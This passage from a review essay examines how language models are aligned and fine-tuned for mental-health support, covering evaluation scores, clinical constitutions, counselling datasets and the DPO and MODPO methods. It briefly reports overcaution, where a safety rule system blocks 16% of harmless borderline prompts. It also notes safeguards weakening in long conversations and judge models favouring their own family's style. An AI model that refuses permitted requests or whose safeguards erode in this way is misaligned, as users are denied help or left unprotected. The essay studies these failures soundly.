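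The companion framework for evaluation, HAAS-e (Human-AI Alignment and Safety Evaluation), has four criteria: trustworthiness, fairness, empathy and helpfulness. Badawi and colleagues also define four scores:

- The Contextual Empathy and Emotional Score combines how well a reply fits the user's concerns with how well it fits their emotions, using human counsellors' evaluations.
- The Cultural Sensitivity Index is an expert rating of how well the reply suits the user's cultural background.
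- The Personalization Appropriateness Score measures how well the reply fits the user's history with the model.
- The Actionability and Safety Assessment is the probability that the user takes the recommended action, given the reply, or P(action taken | reply).

These definitions need much more work. The empathy score is a weighted sum, but Badawi and colleagues give neither the weights nor a way to calculate "fit". The actionability score is meant to capture beneficial action, but its formula has no term for benefit. If a chatbot told someone with a fear of germs to wash their hands once more, they would very likely do it, and the reply would score well. Badawi and colleagues also call for randomised trials, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and comparisons between models. The trials would probably reveal more than any of the four scores.

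### A clinical constitution and the case for trusting it

Williams and colleagues propose a clinical constitution based on professional practice. It would put long-term wellbeing ahead of immediate reassurance, autonomy ahead of dependency, and honest engagement ahead of validation that reinforces a false belief. They note that these values already appear in professional codes, including those of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy and the APA. Clinicians would help write the constitution, with input from people who have lived with mental illness. Training would reward clinically appropriate friction as well as helpfulness, and clinicians would label the examples. After release, the developer would monitor conversations across sessions, as a clinical supervisor follows a case, and provide a way to escalate problems and report harm. For this monitoring, Williams and colleagues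 see promise in SIM-VAIL, a method for detecting exchanges that gradually reinforce a user's vulnerabilities.

Williams and colleagues call the combined argument alignment plausibility, by analogy with biological plausibility. Just as the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor has to explain to regulators how its light signal tracks blood flow, the maker of a therapy chatbot would have to explain why the chatbot's values, training and oversight should together lead to good outcomes, and support the explanation with evidence from before and after release. They sketch such a case for a fictional product, TheraGPT, with one main claim for each of the three levels, each supported by smaller claims and evidence. If monitoring uncovers a problem, the developer goes back and revises the values or the training. The argument would apply to a particular product, purpose and population, and could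 not simply carry over to everything built on the same model.

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it is incapable of harm, because outside controls prevent harm, or because it can be trusted not to cause harm even though it could. A chatbot that discusses suicide can plainly give a harmful reply, and filters on single messages miss harms that accumulate across messages. Williams and colleagues conclude that only the argument from trust is left, and they accept that it is the hardest to make. They also concede that the science of measuring alignment is young compared with the mature science of physiology that supports biological plausibility.

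Their proposal would be most useful as an initial requirement. Australia's regulator has already said that general-purpose models used for medical purposes may count as medical devices, so developers will need some way to organise their evidence. But Williams and colleagues go too far in treating the three claims together as sufficient. Many drugs with a convincing mechanism have failed in trials, and a well-argued constitution could also fail when tested.

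There is some evidence that specific principles work better than general ones. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a very small Llama model on mental health conversations, one with vague principles such as promoting wellbeing and the other with specific ones such as including the 988 crisis line. Evaluators scored replies to 100 queries on a 50-point scale. The model trained on specific principles scored 24.08, the one trained on vague principles 18.29 and the untrained model 13.74. An untrained model three times the size scored 19.92. The gain is encouraging, but part of it was almost guaranteed, because one of the five scoring guidelines rewarded crisis resources and the model with specific principles was trained to provide them. Even that model scored below 3 out of 10 on both crisis guidelines. None of its four principles dealt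 with friction.

Writing a clear rule doesn't ensure that a judging model will apply it. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules for chatbot replies, including one that certain replies must contain a crisis resource. An LLM judge given the rules called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of 65 replies that already had one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it correctly identified one in 54 of those 55. This is an example of the gap that Williams and colleagues worry about between a constitution and the model that enforces it.

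Lyu and colleagues instead had the model report facts and ordinary software apply the rules, so every verdict is traceable. The system was also overcautious. After a revision that included the clinicians' decisions, the share of replies it would have blocked rose from 6% to 16% on 500 borderline prompts that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless.

Another of the four rules covers conversations about self-harm or disordered eating. It forbids the chatbot from giving numeric targets or endorsing the behaviour, but always allows it to validate the user's emotion. The rule would have ruled out Tessa's advice about calorie deficits. It doesn't cover obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and like the other rules, it applies to one exchange at a time.

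### One request for reassurance

Suppose a woman has told a chatbot that she has OCD, that her worst fears are about contamination, and that she has started exposure therapy. On Tuesday she writes that she touched a handrail at the station and has washed her hands twice, and she asks whether she could still have caught something. She asked about the same handrail on Sunday and Monday, and both times the chatbot told her that the risk was tiny.

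Williams and colleagues say that a constitution should tell a model to decline reassurance that would reinforce avoidance. A clause for this case might read:

> If a user has said they have OCD and asks again about a fear you have already addressed, acknowledge the distress but do not repeat the reassurance, and explain why. Refer to the plan they have made with their therapist, or offer to help them find a therapist. If they mention a new and real hazard, give normal safety advice first.

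This wording is only an illustration, and a clinician would want to revise it. The condition at the start is there so that the model still gives ordinary hygiene advice to anyone who asks twice. The condition depends on what the user has disclosed, because inferring OCD from repeated questions would be a diagnosis, and Tavory thinks a model should not diagnose without a licensed therapist. The last sentence covers the case where she has pricked her finger on a discarded needle.

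The rejected reply in the training pair might be: "You're safe. Handrails are very low risk, and you've washed twice. Message me whenever the worry comes back." It is kind and accurate, and a crowd worker would probably choose it. The preferred reply might be: "That sounds like a miserable evening. We talked about the handrail on Sunday and Monday, and the relief didn't last. I think answering again would make the OCD worse, so I'm going to leave the question open, even though that's hard. What did you and your therapist agree to try when you want to wash?"

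A model trained on a single pair might learn to withhold information. The developer would also need a pair in which the preferred reply is chosen over a cold refusal to discuss medical questions. In another pair, someone without OCD should ask about raw chicken for the first time, and the preferred reply should be a plain answer. Raters would also need to see the earlier conversations, because a clinician who saw only Tuesday's message might reasonably pick the reassuring reply.

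To judge whether the approach was working, a supervisor would need more evidence than good replies on Tuesday. Over the next six weeks, the supervisor could count how often she asked for reassurance about contamination, including indirect requests such as asking what the chatbot would do in her place. The supervisor would also check how often the model reassured her, and whether it did so more as conversations grew longer. If her requests rose for two weeks running, or the model kept reassuring her, a clinician would read the conversations. If her requests fell, she might be getting better or might have found another chatbot that answers, so the supervisor would also need to ask her how long she spends washing and which places she avoids.

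That kind of supervision conflicts with privacy. Tavory recommends that developers avoid storing identifiable conversations where possible and leave them on the user's device, but a supervisor needs weeks of them. The app could do the counting on her phone and, with her permission, share a summary or particular conversations with a clinician, but she may choose to leave out the worst evenings.

The harder question is whether she agreed to this. Patients in exposure therapy normally know why the therapist is withholding reassurance and have accepted the plan. Tronto warns of paternalism, in which carers assume they know what a person needs better than the person does. A chatbot that refused to answer an adult's question without her prior agreement would come close to it. The developer could have the chatbot ask her on a calm day how she would like it to handle these requests. She could change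 her mind, but the change might take effect the next morning, so that she couldn't undo the plan in the middle of a panic. The clause suits a user with no therapist much less well, because she might get only the anxiety from the refusal, without the treatment that makes it worthwhile.

### Whether training can represent an obligation

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, accept that preference training addresses real safety problems, but they argue that it cannot represent the obligations that arise in a long relationship. They describe a preference as something a user would choose if asked, whereas a relational obligation comes from the way a system is designed, often without anyone having chosen it. If a companion app remembers someone's troubles and mirrors their moods every night, the person may become attached over months. They argue that no pair of replies can capture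 that dependency, because it is a feature of the whole history rather than of any one message.

An obvious response is to reward whole conversations. A developer could show clinicians two six-week histories of the woman with OCD, one in which her requests become less frequent and one in which they become more frequent, and train the model on the clinicians' choice. Preference training can compare more than single replies, so Pasandi and Pasandi are wrong if they mean that no comparison could capture cumulative harm.

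This would be difficult in practice. A single score for six weeks of messages gives little indication of which of several hundred replies caused harm, so the model would need many histories to learn from. Real outcomes take a long time to measure, are missing for people who stop using the product, and depend on much besides the chatbot. Simulated users give faster results, but a model trained on them learns what works on them, which may not work on real people. The choice of score also matters more than the length of the conversation. If the developer rewarded the user's satisfaction over six weeks, or the number of times she came back, training would produce dependency more efficiently than before.

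Training could not meet some obligations even if a model earned a perfect score. It could not have given Rachel a decent ending, because the company made the decision to start charging. Pasandi and Pasandi's framework, Relate, includes proposals for decisions of this sort. Before release, developers would assess how features such as memory and a consistent persona might affect vulnerable users. Makers of companion apps would need a transition plan before changing a chatbot's personality, and clinical oversight for therapeutic uses. These duties grow with the depth of the relationship, though the pair admit that nobody yet has a validated way to measure that depth. Relate also extends precautionary moral consideration to some AI systems, but the argument about users' dependency doesn't rely on it.

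### Whether a model can care, and who uses the word

Some critics think care ethics should not be applied to language models. Tavory quotes the ethicists Sedlakova and Trachsel, who say that conversational AI "cannot care for patients" because it is not a moral and rational agent. They also say that a chatbot that communicates like a therapist can lead people to expect care from it, even when it states that it is only a robot. If Noddings is right that care begins with seeing the other person's side, it is hard to see how a program trained to predict text and win preference comparisons could care.

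This objection doesn't defeat most of the proposals, because they place the obligations on people. Tavory assigns the duty of care to the developer. Tronto holds that institutions can care well or badly, and a hospital can arrange its staff and routines around patients' needs without having feelings. Badawi and colleagues respond by limiting the model to initial support and triage, with human responders for risky or ambiguous cases. That would help a clinic that has responders available, but it does little for someone alone with a general-purpose chatbot. The objection does imply that developers shouldn't train a model by rewarding it for telling users that it cares about them, because the claim invites the trust that Sedlakova and Trachsel are worried about.

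In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green (2026) warns of care-washing, where the language of wellbeing and dignity disguises conduct that serves the company. Her examples of companies adopting the language of care are Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which refers to genuine care, and an OpenAI policy document that recommends moving displaced workers into the care economy. She doesn't show that either company is acting in bad faith. She argues that the language lends moral authority whether or not the conduct matches it, and that people may come to expect less of care once they accept that software can provide it. She also fears that governments will treat AI as a substitute for spending on human carers, most of whom are women.

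Green also helped create the 6-Pack of Care, so she evidently doesn't object to the word "care" itself. She wants carers and the people they look after to define it, and to have minimum standards they can hold companies to. The best protection against care-washing would be claims that outsiders can check. They could check whether a company gave the 60 days' notice it had promised before closing a service, but they can't check "We care about your wellbeing." Alignment plausibility could itself become a kind of care-washing, because Williams and colleagues leave the choice of metrics largely to the developer. They suggest that regulators might set minimum expectations. Without those, a company could build a persuasive case around whichever measures it already does well on.

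### Which version of good care

Therapists disagree about what good care is. An exposure therapist would withhold the answer about the handrail, while a counsellor from a less directive tradition might use the session to explore what the fear means to her and be reluctant to set tasks. Ideas of good care also differ between cultures. If a Muslim user asks whether his washing before prayer was valid, he may be asking an ordinary religious question, or he may be asking because of OCD that centres on prayer. A model trained only on the contamination example could treat his faith as a symptom. Tronto calls a related danger parochialism, in which carers favour the people closest to them. A constitution written by clinicians from one country could easily have this flaw.

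Williams and colleagues reply that a clinical constitution should set a minimum standard and allow a range of defensible approaches above it, with versions suited to different cultures. This resembles the overlapping consensus that Arzberger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. For example, a therapist and an imam who disagree about much else might still agree that the man who asks about prayer doesn't need to wash a fifth time. Arzberger and colleagues caution that such a consensus may be impossible where values are deeply opposed, and that seeking one can push minority views aside.

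A developer could also let users choose among the approaches that meet the minimum standard. But most people with OCD would probably choose the version that gives reassurance when they are in the middle of a compulsion. The standard would have to exclude that version for them, so its writers would be overriding some users' wishes for the sake of their health. Clinicians make such decisions too, but they have met the patient and can revise the decision the following week.

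## Experiments in fine-tuning on counselling conversations

A developer could fine-tune a model on conversations with people who already provide good care, without having to define what good care is. The choice of conversations matters a great deal because the model picks up both the good and bad habits of whoever wrote the replies.

### Where the conversations come from

Counselling is confidential, so most researchers have to use a substitute for real conversations. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did get real ones from Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention chatline. Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *MentalChat16K*, combined dialogues generated by a language model with coaching sessions that a model had condensed and reworded. Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *From Reddit to Generative AI*, used posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/Anxiety.

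| Data | Size | Who wrote the replies | Protection of identities | What it teaches badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahar crisis chats | 30,232 in Hebrew and 2,376 in Arabic, of which the project used 1,000 each | Trained volunteers, with therapists on duty | Software removed names and other identifiers, then phone numbers | What to do when a chat goes badly |
| Sessions with hospice caregivers | 378 transcripts, turned into 6,338 question-and-answer pairs | Behavioural health coaches, reworded by a Mistral model | Researchers checked the reworded text by hand | Asking a question and waiting |
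| r/Anxiety posts | 21,000 posts for training | Other forum users | Users were already anonymous | Empathy and restraint |
| Synthetic dialogues | 9,775 question-and-answer pairs | GPT-3.5 | No real clients | Anything GPT-3.5 gets wrong about counselling |

Sahar's counsellors rate each chat from 1 to 5 for how well they managed to help, and Astrin and colleagues kept only chats rated 4 or 5. This filter should remove some poor counselling. It probably also removes many chats in which the person got angry, stopped answering or was still in danger at the end, which is when a volunteer would most want help.

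The caregivers' sessions also lost their back-and-forth, because the Mistral model turned each page of transcript into one question and one answer. The answers average about 236 words. Few coaches would talk for that long without stopping, so a model trained on these pairs learns to give long, uninterrupted answers. The caregivers were also an unusual group. Of the 421 who gave their details, 415 were women, and most were white.

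Synthetic dialogues are inexpensive to produce and don't reveal anyone's private information. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of 9,775 dialogue pairs on 33 topics, such as anxiety and family conflict, and Xu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 100. Therabot's developers had experts write the dialogues, which was slower.

### Retraining a small part of a model

Training all of a model's billions of weights takes hardware that few charities own. Most of these projects therefore use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights.

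The weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. Correcting every entry in a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would take 16.8 million new numbers. LoRA instead trains a matrix A with 4,096 rows and 64 columns and a matrix B with 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product AB is the same size as W, and the model uses W + AB in place of W. Together, A and B contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the full correction. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

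The 64 in this example is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. Xu and colleagues used a rank of 64 and trained about 2% of their models' parameters. They also stored the frozen weights in a compressed, four-bit form, a variant called QLoRA, so they needed only one graphics processor. Astrin and colleagues used a rank of only 8. Adapters this small can change a model's style, but it is less clear whether they can teach it clinical judgment. Neither team compared them with full retraining.

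### Imitating a suicide-prevention chatline

Sahar handles more than 50,000 chats a year, and volunteers on such services often manage several at once. CARE suggests a reply, and the volunteer decides what to send.

Astrin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, for each language. They trained each version to predict the counsellor's next message from the chat so far. The training penalised mistakes only on the counsellor's words, so the model didn't also learn to write like someone in distress. They used 800 chats per language for training, which gave 12,100 examples in Hebrew and 9,970 in Arabic, and held back another 200 per language for testing.

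CARE's replies were much closer to the counsellors' than those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models without fine-tuning, all given the same supportive system prompt. One measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases with the counsellors' replies from 0 to 100. CARE scored 6.1 in Hebrew and 20.4 in Arabic, while none of those models scored above 2.1 in either. The Arabic score is surprisingly high for free conversation, and stock phrases such as greetings may explain part of it.

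The researchers also checked whether CARE gave the same kind of reply as the counsellor, such as reflecting a feeling, asking an open question or making a suggestion. It did so 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, more often than the untrained models. The software that sorted the replies was imperfect, because it had learned from an untrained Gemma model's labels. Compared with a psychologist, that model was poor at recognising suggestions.

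Two of the published replies show the change in style. Gemma without fine-tuning recommended contacting a mental health professional. CARE's reply to someone with social anxiety acknowledged how helpless they felt and asked whether they could think of one thing that would make them happy now. CARE's reply is warmer, but a person in despair may have no answer to that question. The system prompt had instructed every model to suggest a professional to anyone in immediate distress, so Gemma may just have been following that instruction.

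### Why resembling a counsellor's reply is weak evidence

Suppose the counsellor's recorded reply to the 1 a.m. message about the silent sister was "Are you thinking about ending your life?" A model that wrote "Have you had any thoughts of suicide?" would share one word with it and score close to zero on BLEU. "I'm glad you aren't thinking about ending your life" would score far higher because it repeats five words in a row, even though it would make it harder for the sender to say yes. BERTScore, another common measure, uses a language model to compare meanings, so it should recognise the paraphrase. But it can still give a high score to two sentences on the same subject when one is a question and the other assumes the answer.

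A larger problem, which better software wouldn't fix, is that the recorded reply may not have helped. In CARE's data, the only evidence that a reply helped is the counsellor's own rating of the whole chat. A Hebrew chat has about fifteen replies, and some of them were probably mistakes. There are also usually several good things to say next. One experienced counsellor might ask about suicide straight away and another might first ask what happened on Sunday, and a model that copied either would score lower when compared with the other's reply.

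Percentage increases can make these scores look better than they are. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained GPT-2, a very small and old model, partly by rewarding it for matching therapists' lines in sessions performed by actors. Its BLEU score rose by 428%, but only from 0.0021 to 0.0111 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A large rise in similarity shows that training changed the model in the intended direction, which is useful to know early in a project. Astrin and colleagues accept that similarity can't stand in for clinical effectiveness, and they want practising counsellors to rate the suggestions. An easy first test would be to show counsellors CARE's suggestion and the recorded reply, unlabelled, and ask which they would send.

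CARE's evaluation is typical of the field. In their systematic review, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies of counselling chatbots published between January 2020 and May 2025. Eleven scored word overlap or variety of wording. Eighteen had people judge the chatbot, usually on qualities such as empathy and fluency. None was a registered randomised trial; the Therabot trial came out in this period but isn't among the twenty. Only three mentioned possible harms, all briefly, and none systematically tested safety with high-risk users.

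The review still rates nearly all of the studies as low risk on their evaluation measures. Studies seem to get this rating for describing their measures clearly, whether or not those measures show anything about care.

### Two judges and two verdicts

Xu and colleagues avoided relying on a single correct reply by having judges score each answer on its own merits. They fine-tuned seven open models on the caregivers' sessions, on the synthetic dialogues and on both together, producing 21 new versions. The models then answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum. Two LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including empathy, safety and respect for boundaries.

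Most fine-tuned versions scored higher than the model they came from, but the gain depended heavily on the starting model. A version of Llama 2 that had not yet been trained as an assistant rose from an average of 4.02 to 7.87 after training on the synthetic dialogues. Mistral-Instruct, which was already an assistant, went from 7.99 to 8.04, and it fell to 7.76 when trained on the caregivers' sessions. Two other assistants, Vicuna and Zephyr, gained less than 0.7. A fourth, Mixtral-Instruct, gained about 2.5, but it had started unusually low. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer questions at all, which modern assistants can already do.

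The judges also disagreed about which data worked better. GPT-4 almost always rated models trained on the synthetic dialogues higher, while Gemini usually gave higher ratings to those trained on the caregivers' sessions. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours text in the style of GPT-3.5, an earlier model in the same family. After Mistral-Instruct was trained on the caregivers' sessions, its safety score fell from 7.84 to 7.05 with GPT-4 as the judge but rose from 7.86 to 7.90 with Gemini.

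A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, with backgrounds in computer science and medical sciences, also ranked a sample of the answers. They mostly preferred the fine-tuned models, often those trained on synthetic data, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.44). Rankings by counsellors would have been more informative. The researchers themselves advise against using such models in practice for now.

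### What an anxiety forum taught

Kursuncu and colleagues wanted training data from people who really had anxiety. They kept posts with at least one comment whose upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than four, and trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to produce replies like those comments.

Fine-tuning made the replies easier to read. The reading level of GPT-3.5's replies fell from roughly ninth grade to sixth grade, which could help someone too anxious to concentrate. But evaluators with clinical experience, who judged 350 replies from each version, found the fine-tuned replies worse in almost every other way.

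| Share of replies judged | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 94.1% | 70.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Sympathetic | 42.7% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Practical and relevant | 85.7% | 52.2% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
| Free of toxic language | 100% | 95.9% | 100% | 98.1% |

The figures for practical and relevant replies are the least reliable. The two main evaluators agreed only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance for a yes-or-no question, and a third evaluator settled the disagreements. They agreed about 70% of the time on empathy and 97% on toxic language. In automated scoring, insults and swearing also rose from a low level, and GPT-3.5 reflected back what the person had said much less.

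Kursuncu and colleagues think the fine-tuning probably undid some of the models' earlier safety training. The comments themselves may have contributed just as much. "Same here, it's hell" can be a great comfort from another person with anxiety but means very little from a language model. Upvotes also record what other readers liked, which can differ from what helps the person who posted. The researchers recommend filtering out harmful comments before training, though they didn't test whether that would restore the models' empathy.

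### Training a small model to notice danger

Some fine-tuned models check users' messages for signs of danger without replying to them. If such a model is small enough to run on a phone, the messages can stay there. In *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) tried this approach by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model with adapters.

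The data began as 15,869 real posts about stress, depression and similar problems. GPT-3.5 rewrote each post in safe, borderline and unsafe versions, and a small model learned to recognise the unsafe ones and sort them by type of danger. It averaged 86% on the three most common types, compared with 82% for a Llama model seventy times its size that was given only a few examples in its prompt. The small model needed less than two gigabytes of memory.

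The small model did better on average because it was stronger on violence and drugs. But on suicide and self-harm, the result that matters most for a crisis service, it was right 81% of the time, while the large model was right at least 95% of the time.

It is also doubtful whether the test texts resemble what people write. Three trainee psychotherapists checked 210 of them and agreed with about 85% of the labels, so the categories are reasonable. But the instructions required GPT-3.5 to put an explicit danger into every unsafe text, and one published example begins "Me witnessing explosions in a war-torn city". The fine-tuning test also left out the borderline texts. The message about the silent sister, which only hints at suicide, would probably have been borderline, so the 81% is little evidence of whether the model would catch it.

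### When instructions might be enough

Fine-tuning takes data, money and time, whereas a developer can write a better prompt in an afternoon. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, built LLM4CBT from GPT-4 and a set of instructions, with no retraining. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people notice and question the thoughts that accompany their distress. The instructions told the model to act as a therapist and explained how to uncover those thoughts through successive questions. They also told it to reflect the patient's thoughts and normalise their situation instead of offering a solution.

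Kim and colleagues tested LLM4CBT on 7,669 therapist replies from real sessions. GPT-4 judged whether the model had made the same broad kind of move as the therapist, such as asking a question or offering a solution. The match rate rose from 16% with a plain prompt to 43% with the LLM4CBT instructions. However, by the researchers' own count, 51% of the therapists' replies were questions, so a program that always asked a question would have scored higher than LLM4CBT. The researchers also gave the model only the patient's latest message, which left it little basis for deciding when a question was the wrong move.

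The simulated sessions are more encouraging. When a simulated patient with post-traumatic stress disorder wasn't ready to talk, LLM4CBT stopped asking questions and said it would wait, while the plain version said it was an AI and asked another question. These sessions lasted only four rounds, and the researchers left out patients who were suicidal or in acute distress. ChatGPT's safeguards have weakened in long conversations, and the effect of instructions might weaken too.

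None of these studies compares a carefully written prompt with fine-tuning on the same counselling task. The models compared with CARE were at a disadvantage because they had a general prompt about being supportive, with no examples of how Sahar's volunteers write. The classifier experiment comes closest to a fair comparison. With a few examples in its prompt, the one-billion-parameter model averaged 38%, against 86% after fine-tuning, while the largest model reached 82% from examples alone. Prompting can apparently get a strong model to do much of what a weak model needs fine-tuning to do.

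For a low-risk task with a strong general model, it makes sense to try prompting the model with instructions before fine-tuning it, especially if the goal is something the model can already do, such as asking more questions. Fine-tuning is easier to justify when the model must be small or run locally. Sahar's privacy rules, for example, ruled out sending chats to commercial models. Fine-tuning may also help a service whose language or house style general models handle badly. For people at immediate risk of suicide, there isn't enough evidence to use either approach without a human counsellor.

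### Whether people agreed to this

In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message, had been sharing anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created to sell customer service software. The charity said that users had agreed to its terms. After heavy criticism, it ended the arrangement within days. Many critics worried less about hackers or leaks than about whether someone in the middle of a crisis could meaningfully agree to commercial use of their words.

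Therapy companies now hold far more of this material. Talkspace, which offers therapy by text and video, has told investors that it holds 140 million messages and has used its data to help train a chatbot, according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. Its privacy policy allows it to use conversations to "develop new products". Users in the European Union can opt out of some uses of their data, while Americans can only ask for deletion or stop using the service. Talkspace built the chatbot, Tee, on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data and launched it in June 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*.

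Clients whose therapist uses note-taking software may not see the software's terms. Some companies' terms allow them to sell therapy records and use them to train other AI systems, according to Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025), but one company told Michigan Public (2026) that it does not train on therapy content. SimplePractice, whose software many therapists use for billing and scheduling, announced in 2026 that it would keep AI-made session transcripts by default after removing identifying details, and therapists objected, as ClearHealthCosts (2026) reported. Keeping transcripts makes it possible to train on them later.

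Companies usually answer that the data are anonymous. US privacy law has a standard list of details to remove, such as names and telephone numbers, but a life story can identify someone without any of them. The Talkspace client in Proof News' report was a nurse practitioner who lost her job when she was nearly nine months pregnant, and her former colleagues could recognise her from that alone. Her case also shows a danger unrelated to AI. She sued her employer for discrimination, and its lawyers used a court order to obtain her messages to her therapist, which revealed much more than a conventional therapist's brief notes would have.

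Academic projects are more careful, but they also leave the question of consent partly open. The hospice caregivers signed consent forms for a study of therapy, while the research group gave permission to publish the reworded transcripts. Astrin and colleagues describe in detail how they removed identifying information from Sahar's chats, but they don't say whether the people who wrote to Sahar had agreed to this use.

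A fairer approach would be to ask people for permission to use their transcripts some time after the crisis, separately from the terms of service, and to tell them whether a company would profit. The dataset would be smaller and probably skewed towards people who felt the service had helped them. The request would also have to come before training, because deleting a transcript afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

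## Experiments in training on clinicians' and clients' preferences

The result of preference training depends heavily on who or what chooses between the two replies in each pair. In most care experiments so far, another language model made the choice, following the researchers' instructions. Clinicians asked to judge replies have often disagreed with one another.

### How DPO learns from a pair of replies

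Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics of DPO. Training makes the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

> L = −E( log σ(βD) )
>
> where D = log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

- x is the user's message, with any earlier conversation. y⁺ is the reply the judge chose, and y⁻ is the one the judge rejected.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to message x. π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before training.
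- log is the natural logarithm. Each log term is zero if training has not changed that reply's probability, positive if training has raised it and negative if training has lowered it. D is therefore how far the model has moved towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. With a smaller β, the same preference moves the model further.
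- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Here it gives the model's implied probability that a judge would pick y⁺.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

The formula assumes that every reply has a hidden score, its reward, and that the probability of choosing one reply over another is σ of the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Rafailov and colleagues start from a model that maximises reward without moving too far from the reference. For such a model, a reply's reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the message. That term is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the difference, and the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model.

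Suppose the judge chose the soothing reply over the probing one for the message sent at one in the morning about the silent sister. Before training, D is zero, so σ is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the soothing reply's probability and halves the probing reply's, D becomes 1.39 and σ rises to 0.53. Further training keeps favoring the soothing reply, though less and less as σ approaches 1, whether or not that reply was safe, because the formula has no term for safety.

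### Adding a margin for safety

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced, can take account of a second quality. The developer trains on one set of preferences, such as which reply is more empathetic, and builds a reward model for each other quality. With safety as the only other quality, the loss becomes:

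> L = −E( log σ( (β/w₁)D − (w₂/w₁)( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) ) )

Here r is the safety reward model's score, and the weights on empathy (w₁) and safety (w₂) add up to 1. The part containing r is the margin. Each additional quality adds a similar term to the margin.

As an invented example, suppose the safety model scores the soothing reply −1 and the probing reply +1, both weights are 0.5, and β is again 0.1. The margin is −2, and subtracting it adds 2, so at the start of training σ(2) is 0.88. The loss is already low, so training pushes only weakly toward the soothing reply. If the soothing reply were safer by the same amount, the margin would be +2 and the push much stronger. The last column below gives the size of the push on D from one pair.

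| Method and pair | σ at the start | Push towards the soothing reply |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| MODPO, soothing reply less safe | 0.88 | 0.024 |
| MODPO, soothing reply safer | 0.12 | 0.176 |

Even in the second row, the push is towards the less safe reply, because the margin can weaken what the model learns from a single pair but can't reverse it. A reversal becomes possible when judges disagree. If 73% choose the soothing reply and 27% the probing one, each choice of the probing reply gets the stronger push because it is also the safer reply. The total push is then 0.27 × 0.176, or about 0.047, towards the probing reply and 0.73 × 0.024, or about 0.017, towards the soothing one, so the net push is towards the reply that the minority chose.

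MODPO is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, again without drifting too far from the reference model. The sum sets no minimum for any single reward, so with equal weights, a reply that gains three points of empathy and loses two points of safety still scores higher overall.

### Clients' priorities and simulated judges

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh et al., 2026) applied MODPO to therapy. The researchers first surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the previous two years about five qualities: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for autonomy. Empathy came first for 62.7%, but respondents thought all five mattered, with average ratings between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety because clinical practice requires it. Since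 the survey didn't cover safety, it can't show how much safety clients would give up for more empathy.

The researchers turned 150 of the respondents' questionnaires into personas, with details such as age, diagnosis, views on AI and priorities in therapy. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. For each post, GPT-5 ranked the replies while playing each of 50 personas, and the replies ranked best and worst overall became a training pair. The "client preferences" in this experiment are therefore GPT-5's predictions of what such clients would prefer, because the respondents did not rank the replies themselves.

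The researchers trained Mistral in five ways and compared the resulting models with each other, with Mistral before this training, and with GPT-4o. For each pair of models, 50 personas not used in training compared replies to 600 new posts and voted on which reply was more empathetic and which was safer.

| Training method | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
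| MODPO on empathy, with a safety margin | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| A joint loss treating both as primary | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merging separate empathy and safety models | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

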